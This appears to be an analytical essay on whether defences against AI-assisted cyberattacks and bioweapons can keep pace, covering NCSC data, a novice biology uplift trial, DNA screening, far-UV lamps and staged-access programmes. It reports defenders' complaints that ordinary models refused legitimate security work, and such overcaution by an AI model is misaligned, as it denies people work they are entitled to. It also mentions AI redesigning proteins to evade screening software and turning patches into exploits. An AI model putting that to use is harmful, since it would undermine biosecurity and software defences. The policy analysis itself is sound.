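Attackers can succeed by using old weaknesses, without finding new flaws. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen a noticeable rise since September in attacks that used autonomous AI tools, some of which had broken into organisations' systems or disrupted their work. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used simple weaknesses that organisations had built up over years, rather than newly discovered flaws or known flaws that nobody had patched, and tools could now find in minutes weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

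Companies originally used such tools to test their own security, and some of the tools are free to download. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers combine them with cheap open models, or with access to other models that they buy from illegal resellers. The NCSC thinks the change is in how quickly, persistently and cheaply people can attack.

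The NCSC's annual report shows that most break-ins begin in familiar ways. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the report's figures for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with a flaw in a public website or similar service, a deceptive message, the misuse of a genuine account, or a weakness in remote access. Organisations reported 1,831 attacks to the NCSC, which gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant.

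This evidence weakens Garfinkel and Dafoe's case for optimism, because removing every flaw from a program would not stop an intruder who has a valid password. It is also awkward for the opposing side, because defenders could prevent many of the attacks with methods they already have. Haigh acknowledges that none of his advice is new. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds their longstanding weaknesses.

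None of these incidents comes close to the destruction in Bostrom's thought experiment. An attack on a single company usually harms only that company and its customers, so *H*, the harm from each success, is small compared with the harm from a contagious virus. *H* could be much larger if thousands of organisations depended on the same flawed component, or if attackers shut down power and hospitals together. Giving more people the tools also leads to more small attacks, which can seriously harm people who rely on a hospital or benefits office even when civilization is not at risk.

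### Who gets the better defences

A bank can hire a security team, buy the newest AI tools and replace old computers. But a hospital may depend on a million-pound scanner whose software the manufacturer no longer updates, and a small firm may have nobody who knows what is connected to its network. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations like the hospital and the small firm, which its subtitle calls trailing-edge. Their position best shows whether better defences will reduce domination.

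In the past, many of these organisations were safe because robbing them was not worth an expert's time. Ruth's raider was deterred when *pG*, his chance of success multiplied by his gain, was less than his costs plus his expected punishment. Suppose a criminal has a 10 per cent chance of getting a £20,000 ransom from a small clinic, so the attack is worth £2,000 to him on average. If the attack takes a week of his time, which he values at £5,000, he will leave the clinic alone even if he doesn't fear being caught.

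Now suppose AI cuts his costs to £150, similar to the price of a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The attack becomes very profitable, although the clinic's defences are no worse. To make it unprofitable again, the clinic would have to cut his chance of success from 10 per cent to below 0.75 per cent. Organisations that relied on being too small to be worth attacking now need real defences.

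They are also the slowest to install patches. The table shows how many computers remain unpatched if attackers start using a flaw a given time after its patch comes out. It assumes that each organisation patches half of its remaining computers in a fixed time. The rates are illustrative.

| Time to patch half of the remaining computers | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 5 days | Attackers need 1 day |
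|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (well-funded company) | almost none | 3% | 50% |
| 10 days (ordinary firm) | 12.5% | 71% | 93% |
| 60 days (hospital with old equipment) | 71% | 94% | 99% |

If attackers need a month, the well-funded company is safe and the ordinary firm is mostly safe. If they need only a day, even the well-funded company has a serious problem unless it patches within hours. Haigh recommends that everyone patch that quickly, and that organisations take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them properly. A hospital that takes a scanner offline may have to cancel appointments or ask staff to carry the images by hand.

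Individuals are in some ways better off than small organisations. Phones and web browsers usually install their own updates, so people get patches even if they know nothing about security. This is the protection by default that Buterin wants. It ends for phones when the manufacturer stops supporting them, which happens soonest to people who buy cheap or second-hand ones. People also can't patch the systems that hold their records or pay their benefits. Some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, were down for days after an AI-powered attack.

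Automatic updates also leave users dependent on the company that sends them. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes possible networks in which AI agents continuously look for flaws and repair them, but Schneier on Security notes that software vendors currently decide when patches come out. Licences would have to change before customers could make their own repairs, which raises questions about compatibility and about who is liable if a repair goes wrong. For a republican, users' dependence on vendors is a good reason to change the licences, since a hospital that may repair its own scanner depends less on the manufacturer's goodwill. But some hospitals couldn't afford to hire anyone to make the repairs, so the poorest organisations would also need shared tools and people to help them.

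If AI makes large companies almost impossible to break into but leaves clinics and small firms open to anyone with £150, average security may well improve. The people who rely on those clinics and firms, however, would still be exposed to strangers who can interfere with their lives at little cost or risk.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The two measurements that matter most are how long a particular organisation takes to install the patch after a flaw is discovered, and how long attackers take before they can use the flaw. The organisation is exposed only if attackers can use the flaw before the patch is installed, and only for the time in between. AI has a good chance of shortening both times, so looking at only one could mislead.

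Averages would hide the organisations in the most danger. If nine hospitals install a patch in one day and a tenth takes 200 days, the median is one day and the mean is about 21, but attackers have more than six months to find the tenth hospital. Researchers should therefore report separately how long the slowest 10% take, among hospitals, small firms and public services as well as large companies. They should also count the systems that will never get a patch.

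We would also need to know how often attackers and defenders who use similar AI models find the same flaws. If the overlap has risen from a few per cent to more than half, software may have passed the turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Developers could help by publishing how many flaws they introduce and repair each month, and how old the unrepaired ones are. A shrinking backlog would be much better evidence that AI helps defenders than a growing number of discoveries would.

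We would learn more from simulated attacks if AISI ran the same range with no defenders, with a human security team and with a team that used AI. Comparing the results would show how much active defence helps and whether it remains as effective when models improve. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges, and to start models both outside and inside the next version of Zero Energy.

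Counts of real attacks are harder to interpret. The number of attacks that organisations report to the NCSC could rise because there are more attacks, or because more victims ask for help. Jason Healey and Tarang Jain have proposed a way to combine such figures. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* describes it as the first framework for judging how defenders are doing collectively. The framework sorts measurements into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and looks at trends in data that security companies and others already publish. If attackers were becoming more active but the harm to victims was falling, defence would be gaining. This would show that people were also becoming harder to dominate only if the harm fell for patients of the slowest hospitals as well as customers of the largest banks.

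## Whether biological defences can keep pace with biological threats

Biology is a harder case for defensive acceleration than software, mainly because its defences take longer to distribute. A software company can send a repair to every customer overnight, but people have to make, deliver and administer every dose of a vaccine, while the pathogen copies itself.

### A race against doubling

A contagious virus can keep spreading without further work from the person who released it, whereas someone who breaks into one clinic's computers usually has to do more work to break into the next. A single release can therefore affect the whole world, and the harm depends largely on how fast everyone else responds. Factories have to make masks, tests and vaccines, lorries have to deliver them, and people have to agree to use them.

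Suppose that an outbreak begins with 100 infected people, and that the number of infections doubles at a steady rate until a vaccine arrives.

| Infections double every | Infections if the vaccine takes 30 days | Infections if it takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 102,400 | most of the world |
| 5 days | 6,400 | 105 million |
| 10 days | 800 | 102,400 |
| 20 days | about 280 | 3,200 |

American and G7 plans aim for a vaccine within 100 days of scientists reading a new virus's genome. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, points out that the omicron variant of Covid infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days. A deliberate attack could leave even less time, because it might start in several places at once.

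The table also shows why slowing a disease is worthwhile even before anyone can stop it. If infections double every ten days instead of every five, there are about a thousandth as many on day 100.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a working biological weapon even though it had money, time and a trained virologist. If AI could supply the missing skill, many more people might succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this worry. The study gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Some, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The participants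 worked on separate tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless, and nobody taught them the laboratory techniques.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the result doesn't rule out an effect of AI. The figures are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would have been or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

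The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. It suggested that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This points to a modest benefit but does not rule out no benefit. People with AI also got further before they gave up. A larger share of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Counting only those who finished within eight weeks could miss part of the effect, because someone who gets most of the way may finish later with more time or help from a more skilled friend.

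Whether newer AI models will help more depends partly on why these helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone. But the models also recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials. An analysis of the participants' conversations by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but people will still need practice to learn manual skills, however good the models become.

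The trial cannot show how much AI models would help. Most of the models in it dated from the first half of 2025, and the newest became available only in the trial's last weeks. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be in real life, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Nor did it measure how much AI helps people who already have training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from AI because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

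### What developers say about newer models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the very specialised experts needed for a new weapon.

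Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gives it the same protections, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 either, but called this judgment much less clear than earlier ones and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

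The company later concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no automated test for CB-2 more recent than May 2026. If models improve every few months and the tests take skilled people a long time to run, testing may fall behind.

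A company may treat a model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, before anyone has watched a novice succeed in a laboratory, so these judgments do not prove that the trial is out of date. Test scores do not prove it either. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But Hong and colleagues chose their models partly because the models had done well on tests of this kind, and the novices who used them still struggled.

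AI is also getting better at helping experts. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect bacteria and may lead to new treatments. They show that AI can help specialists design a complete virus, but not that it could design one that spreads among people, or that a beginner could make one.

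### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the most organised plan for countering this danger. He has a stake in parts of it because he co-founded SecureBio and a foundation that develops software for screening DNA orders.

He expects the worst misuse to come from extremists and zealots, who resemble the extortionist and the nihilist described earlier. In 2022 he estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to make some viruses by following published instructions. He thought they could not yet start a new pandemic because nobody had credibly identified a virus that would cause one.

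He did not expect this protection to last. Other laboratories have typically reproduced a leading laboratory's advance within a year. Undergraduates have managed it within five years and high-school students within 12 or 13. If dangerous techniques spread in the same way, keeping one among specialists gives roughly a decade of protection.

Esvelt would use that time to build ways of detecting outbreaks and preventing infection. He wants governments to gain it by ending funding for research that looks for viruses capable of causing pandemics, and by agreeing a treaty against the crucial experiments. He would also require researchers whose work could cause a catastrophe to insure against it. The scientists who look for such viruses hope to prepare for natural pandemics, but Esvelt thinks their work would kill a hundred times as many people as it saved, because most animal viruses never spread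 to humans. That figure depends on how likely somebody is to misuse the results, which is as uncertain here as in Bostrom's argument.

All of these delaying measures need a gatekeeper who decides which people may do an experiment, publish a result or buy a material. Gatekeepers can protect the public only while people need their permission, so they suit a world in which biological skills are not widespread. An air filter removes a virus no matter who made it or how many others could have, so defences like it suit a world in which many people have those skills.

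### Screening orders for DNA

Screening of DNA orders is the gatekeeping measure closest to general use. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks the customer's identity. If something looks wrong, the company asks questions and may refuse the order. Esvelt estimated that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If 30,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, the combined risk would be about 3 per cent a year, and a hundredfold reduction would lower it to about 0.03 per cent.

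Most of that benefit depends on screening being universal. If even a few suppliers do not screen orders, the people most determined to do harm have a reason to find them. For years the industry relied on voluntary screening. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Jason Gammack, the head of a DNA company, describes this screening as costly and sometimes slow, so a rival that skips it may win the order. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The risk of losing orders to rivals that don't screen helps explain why the manufacturers signed.

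The American government introduced a partial DNA screening requirement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New DNA-making machines for laboratories must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

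The new US rules on synthetic DNA do not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who receive no federal money. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the rules, quotes the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who notes that the rules also leave out the many machines that laboratories already own. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

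Screening in other countries matters too. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Britain's screening guidance is voluntary, though The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty. But suppliers that sell only in their own country would not have that incentive.

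The software also needs constant repair. In October 2025, researchers reported that AI could redesign some proteins so that screening programs no longer recognised them, though they did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The screening companies fixed the gap before the study appeared. Like computer security software, screening software can be updated quickly, but everyone needs to install the updates. Even Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who write for a foundation that funds DNA screening, accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening may become less robust than they had hoped.

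Screening DNA orders interferes much less with ordinary people than the freedom tag would, because few of them ever order DNA. But biologists still need a way to contest a refused order.

### Looking for outbreaks in sewage

Doctors normally notice a new disease when patients turn up with unusual symptoms. A virus that spreads for months before it makes anyone ill could infect a large part of the world first, as HIV did over a much longer period. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in sewage from airports and arriving aircraft daily, then using computers to find any fragment that is becoming more common at an accelerating rate. This method works without a list of known diseases because every pandemic has to grow in this way, including one designed to escape ordinary tests.

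Esvelt estimated in 2022 that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at major airports around the world might cost only tens of millions. No such system yet existed on that scale. Several countries were then building sewage monitoring for known diseases, which is more sensitive but finds only what its operators already know to look for.

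The network gives more warning if it can detect a virus while fewer people carry it. If infections double every five days, a system that detects a virus when one traveller in 10,000 carries it gives about 17 days' more warning than one that detects it at one in 1,000. In the outbreak in the table above, the response would then begin when there were a tenth as many infections.

A mixed sample of sewage does not show which passenger was ill, so monitoring gives a government little new power over individuals. Monitoring works whoever the attacker is, but it prevents infections only if people act on the warning. A government that fears for its tourism or reputation may want to keep the result secret, which is a reason for several countries to monitor arriving flights, so that no one government can suppress the news.

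### Respirators for essential workers

Esvelt thinks the greatest danger in a very lethal pandemic is that the people who supply food, water and power might stay at home, which could kill far more people than the virus itself. He therefore wants to give these workers protective equipment they would trust with their lives. By his count, essential workers in food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing make up about a tenth of the American population.

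Esvelt has in mind a better version of a powered respirator, in which a battery-driven pump supplies filtered air to a mask. It has to be comfortable and leave most of the face visible, because it protects only people who keep it on. It also has to work when someone wears it badly or lifts it to scratch their nose. By 2022 nobody had developed such a product, though he thought it would not require a scientific breakthrough. He estimated that a stockpile for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person.

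Even a good respirator may not prevent infection. Esvelt calculates that a person in a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units of the virus, and that a filtered respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six. That could still be enough to infect someone. Workers could also infect themselves by touching the outside of the mask when they take it off.

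Respirators protect against an airborne disease regardless of who released it, but stockpiling them for essential workers requires somebody to decide who counts as essential. Nurses plainly do, but a government might also include its own officials and leave out cleaners. People without respirators would then depend on that government for their safety. Selling the same equipment to everyone at a low price would fit Buterin's programme better, and regular sales would keep the factories running between pandemics.

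### Ultraviolet light and cleaner air

Many people will not wear a mask for a disease that seems mild, so Esvelt also wants protection that works while they go about their day. Ventilation is a familiar example. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and passengers were considerably safer from Covid there than in other indoor spaces. But ventilating an ordinary building that well is expensive and often noisy.

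The newer idea is far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometres. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet damages skin and eyes. Protein absorbs far-ultraviolet light so strongly that it does not get through the outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye, but it still kills viruses and bacteria, which are much smaller. Ceiling lamps could therefore clean the air while people are in the room.

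A dose of one or two millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 per cent of the infectious particles in the air. An American body that sets workplace limits allowed 478 millijoules per day on the skin when Esvelt was writing. Spread over eight hours, that is about one millijoule a minute, enough to remove 90 per cent of the airborne virus every minute or two. An international body set a limit about twenty times lower and wanted more safety studies before changing it. The existing studies were encouraging but few. In one, hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure.

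A minute or two is fast enough to protect people across a room, but too slow for two people in conversation, who breathe each other's air almost at once. Protecting them would take a much stronger light, perhaps one that comes on only when somebody speaks or coughs. Nobody had shown that such a light was safe. Esvelt accepted that the lamps then on sale probably could not contain a new disease as contagious as measles on their own.

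The lamps were also expensive. Esvelt put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, and hoped employers would pay because common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. If ten people share an office of 100 square metres, their infections cost about $20,000 a year. The lamps would pay for themselves only if they prevented at least half of those infections, and they cannot prevent the ones staff catch at home or on the bus. He expected light-emitting diodes to become much cheaper, but their efficiency first had to improve at least fiftyfold.

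The largest gap in the evidence was that nobody had tested how far the light reduces the spread of disease among people, although laboratory tests had shown that it kills germs. If the light works well, it may be the biological defence best suited to wide diffusion, because it needs no gatekeeper and no effort from the people it protects.

### Faster vaccines

Scientists can design a vaccine of the type used against Covid within a day of reading a virus's genome. Nearly all of the delay comes from testing, manufacturing and distributing it. An AI system that halved the design time would therefore save only about 12 hours out of 100 days. AI could help more by speeding up the later stages. In one experiment, OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it reduced the cost of producing a test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to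 keep the laboratory running, and the result does not show that AI can get vaccines to people faster.

Governments have begun to fund biological defences. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funds and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

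Esvelt supports faster vaccines but does not want to rely on them. Decades of research have not produced an HIV vaccine, and a capable attacker might design a virus to resist known vaccines and drugs. Esvelt wants factories around the world that can start production quickly, and trials that begin among the contacts of the first patients. These measures would help most if lamps and respirators had already slowed the disease.

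Vaccines can protect people without anyone finding the attacker, but regulators approve them, a few companies make them, and governments decide who gets them first. A country without a vaccine factory has to wait for a country that has one, which gives the supplier power over it when it most needs vaccines. Vaccines that people can make locally, which Buterin hopes for, would address this problem better than a larger factory in a rich country.

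### Trials that could narrow the disagreement

The most urgent experiment is to repeat the novice trial with current models and many more people. If about 6.6 per cent succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A second trial should recruit people with some training, because they may be closer to success and better at using the AI's advice. Both trials could use harmless viruses, as the original did.

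Screening is easier to check. Government testers could place realistic orders with suppliers in every major country and count how many flag them. Sewage monitoring can be tested on natural diseases, for example by estimating how many people a new strain of influenza had infected before the network detected it without searching for that strain specifically. For vaccines, the key measure is the number of days until most people in a poor country have had a dose. This can be much longer than the wait for the first dose in a rich country.

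Esvelt has proposed a trial in which an organisation with many sites would install the lamps everywhere, switch them on at a random half of the sites, and test people for infections over a year. Ships would be especially informative, because the crew spend nearly all their time under the same lamps. If each patient would otherwise infect 18 others, an outbreak stops growing only when defences prevent about 94 per cent of infections. If lamps, ventilation and respirators together came close to that, the number of people who knew how to make a virus would matter much less. If they prevented only half, Esvelt's plan would still depend on gatekeepers for the most contagious diseases.

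## How long access to dangerous AI can be restricted, and who decides

If defences will eventually catch up with a dangerous capability, gatekeepers may need to restrict it only temporarily. Staged access relies on this assumption. A developer gives the capability to selected defenders first and to everyone else later, so that the defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. This works only if the head start lasts longer than the repairs take, and it gives whoever selects the defenders some power over everyone who has to wait.

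### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was replying to people who want to keep such capabilities from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of capable models and building in safeguards. She agrees the danger is real but thinks a serious attempt to do this would fail and would damage people's freedom.

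She argues that the best model in the world gets more expensive to train each year, while matching any particular level of ability gets cheaper. If matching today's best model cost $100 million, and the price fell tenfold every year, it would cost $10,000 after four years. A government that wants to follow the most advanced models can watch a few enormous computing clusters. But if it wants to stop anyone from having AI that could help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year, because that level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach.

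Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Bostrom also imagined an atomic bomb that was easy to make, and it led him towards worldwide surveillance. Toner would rather make society harder to hurt in the time before a capability spreads. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already recommended this approach as a complement to restrictions on the models.

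She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for example by keeping the newest models private for some months, which she supports. The other is to recognise a danger sooner. If tests in January show that models will have a certain capability by June, and an open-weight model has it by December, defenders who act on the tests have eleven months instead of six.

Toner doesn't claim this will be enough. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. Several dangers might arrive at once. She also doesn't expect the approach to work against AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

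### How far behind the open models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures how long access can be restricted, since nobody can recall an open-weight model or stop its users from removing its safeguards. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been about four months behind on average since January, on an index that combines many tests of general ability.

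The gap in computer security may be a little longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed models that AISI had already tested. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

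The other Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. Some open models may therefore be more than seven months behind the best closed models at long attacks. But AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

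Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which used a different set of 291 tasks, found a gap of about 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. It could grow for a time, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match them. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

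An attacker who waits six months for an open model also gets a cheaper tool that no company can monitor or switch off. At advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models.

### Whether defenders can finish in time

Software companies customarily have up to 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Their customers then have to install the patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that security teams often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and that many patches require shutting something down.

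Suppose a defender with early access finds a flaw on the first day of the buffer and the software company takes the full 90 days to publish a patch. An ordinary firm then patches half of its unpatched computers every ten days, and a hospital with old equipment patches half every 60 days, as in the earlier example. The table shows how many computers are still unpatched when the buffer ends.

| Length of the buffer | Ordinary firm | Hospital with old equipment |
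|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12.5% | 71% |
| 7 months | almost none | 25% |
| 12 months | almost none | 4% |

A seven-month buffer is thus long enough for most firms but leaves a quarter of the hospital's computers exposed. The software company could help more than any gatekeeper by publishing its patch sooner. If it took 30 days instead of 90, the share of the hospital's computers still exposed after seven months would fall to 12.5 per cent.

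The table assumes that attackers can't use the flaw until the buffer ends. This is too optimistic, because AI has made it much easier to turn a published patch into an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and it built working attacks from eight of them. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks before the updates reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

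The head start on a patched flaw therefore ends when the patch becomes public, even if no open model could have found the flaw by itself. Giving defenders a powerful bug finder leads to more patches, and each patch puts slow organisations in more danger until they install it. Leaving the flaws for attackers to find later could be worse, but early access for software companies needs to come with help for the hospitals that have to install the patches.

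Biology needs a longer buffer. In 2025, Toner thought that AI companies could already foresee models able to help novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun. The American rules on screening DNA orders do not take full effect until October 2027, and nobody has yet tested ultraviolet lamps in enough buildings to know how well they prevent infection. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about four to seven months, the buffer will be too short to get either defence ready. But AISI cautions that its results for computer security do not show how large the gap is in other fields.

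### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public and gave it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too.

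The first members found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws was now the slow part. It expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within six to twelve months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 needed them, 200 members would be 0.1% of that group.

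Many people benefit from Glasswing without being members. When Microsoft repairs Windows, for example, the repair also reaches clinics that use it. But a small company that makes software for a few dozen clinics is unlikely to meet a standard based on 100 million people, even though its customers depend on its software just as much.

Access has widened since then. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, has three levels and allows even individual researchers to apply to use Mythos models with weaker safeguards.

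| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking flaws | Authorised practice attacks | Authorised practice attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Expected wait | Two days | Two weeks, or longer at busy times | No target |

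Anthropic decides on applications for the first two levels and reviews those for the third with the US government. Individuals have to show official photo identification. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work to get Red Team Access. Independent researchers can't get that access, however skilled or trustworthy they are.

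OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) justifies the company's Daybreak programme much as Toner would, as a way to equip trusted defenders before attackers use the same capabilities on a large scale. The programme has two levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), members of Daybreak Blue could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level guardrails against hacking, while members of Daybreak Red could also use the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused legitimate security work.

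OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. It planned to sell the model widely but at first to let only a group of testers, described by Fortune (2026) as a handful of partners, use its most advanced hacking abilities. Daybreak Blue members would get them later. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards for Blue members and relaxes them only for Red members. Its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model requires separate approval. Organisations without their own experts can hire approved security firms that use OpenAI's models for them, but this helps a small hospital only if it can afford the firm.

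The Chinese company Z.ai has also staged access to a model. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, and it delayed publishing the parameters until it had completed safety work. The parameters were public by mid-October, when Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for computer security, so the delay added at most about two months to the buffer.

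### What people who are turned away can do

A republican would ask whether the people subject to these restrictions can help control them, contest them and end them. The companies write the rules of both programmes. Software makers, security firms and government officials have influenced Anthropic's choices, but patients have no vote on whether their hospital's supplier should get access before a bank.

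If Anthropic turns down a defender, they can apply again after seven days with better evidence, but the rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so it decides whether its own suspicions are correct. This is a particular problem in security work, where a practice attack can look much like a real one.

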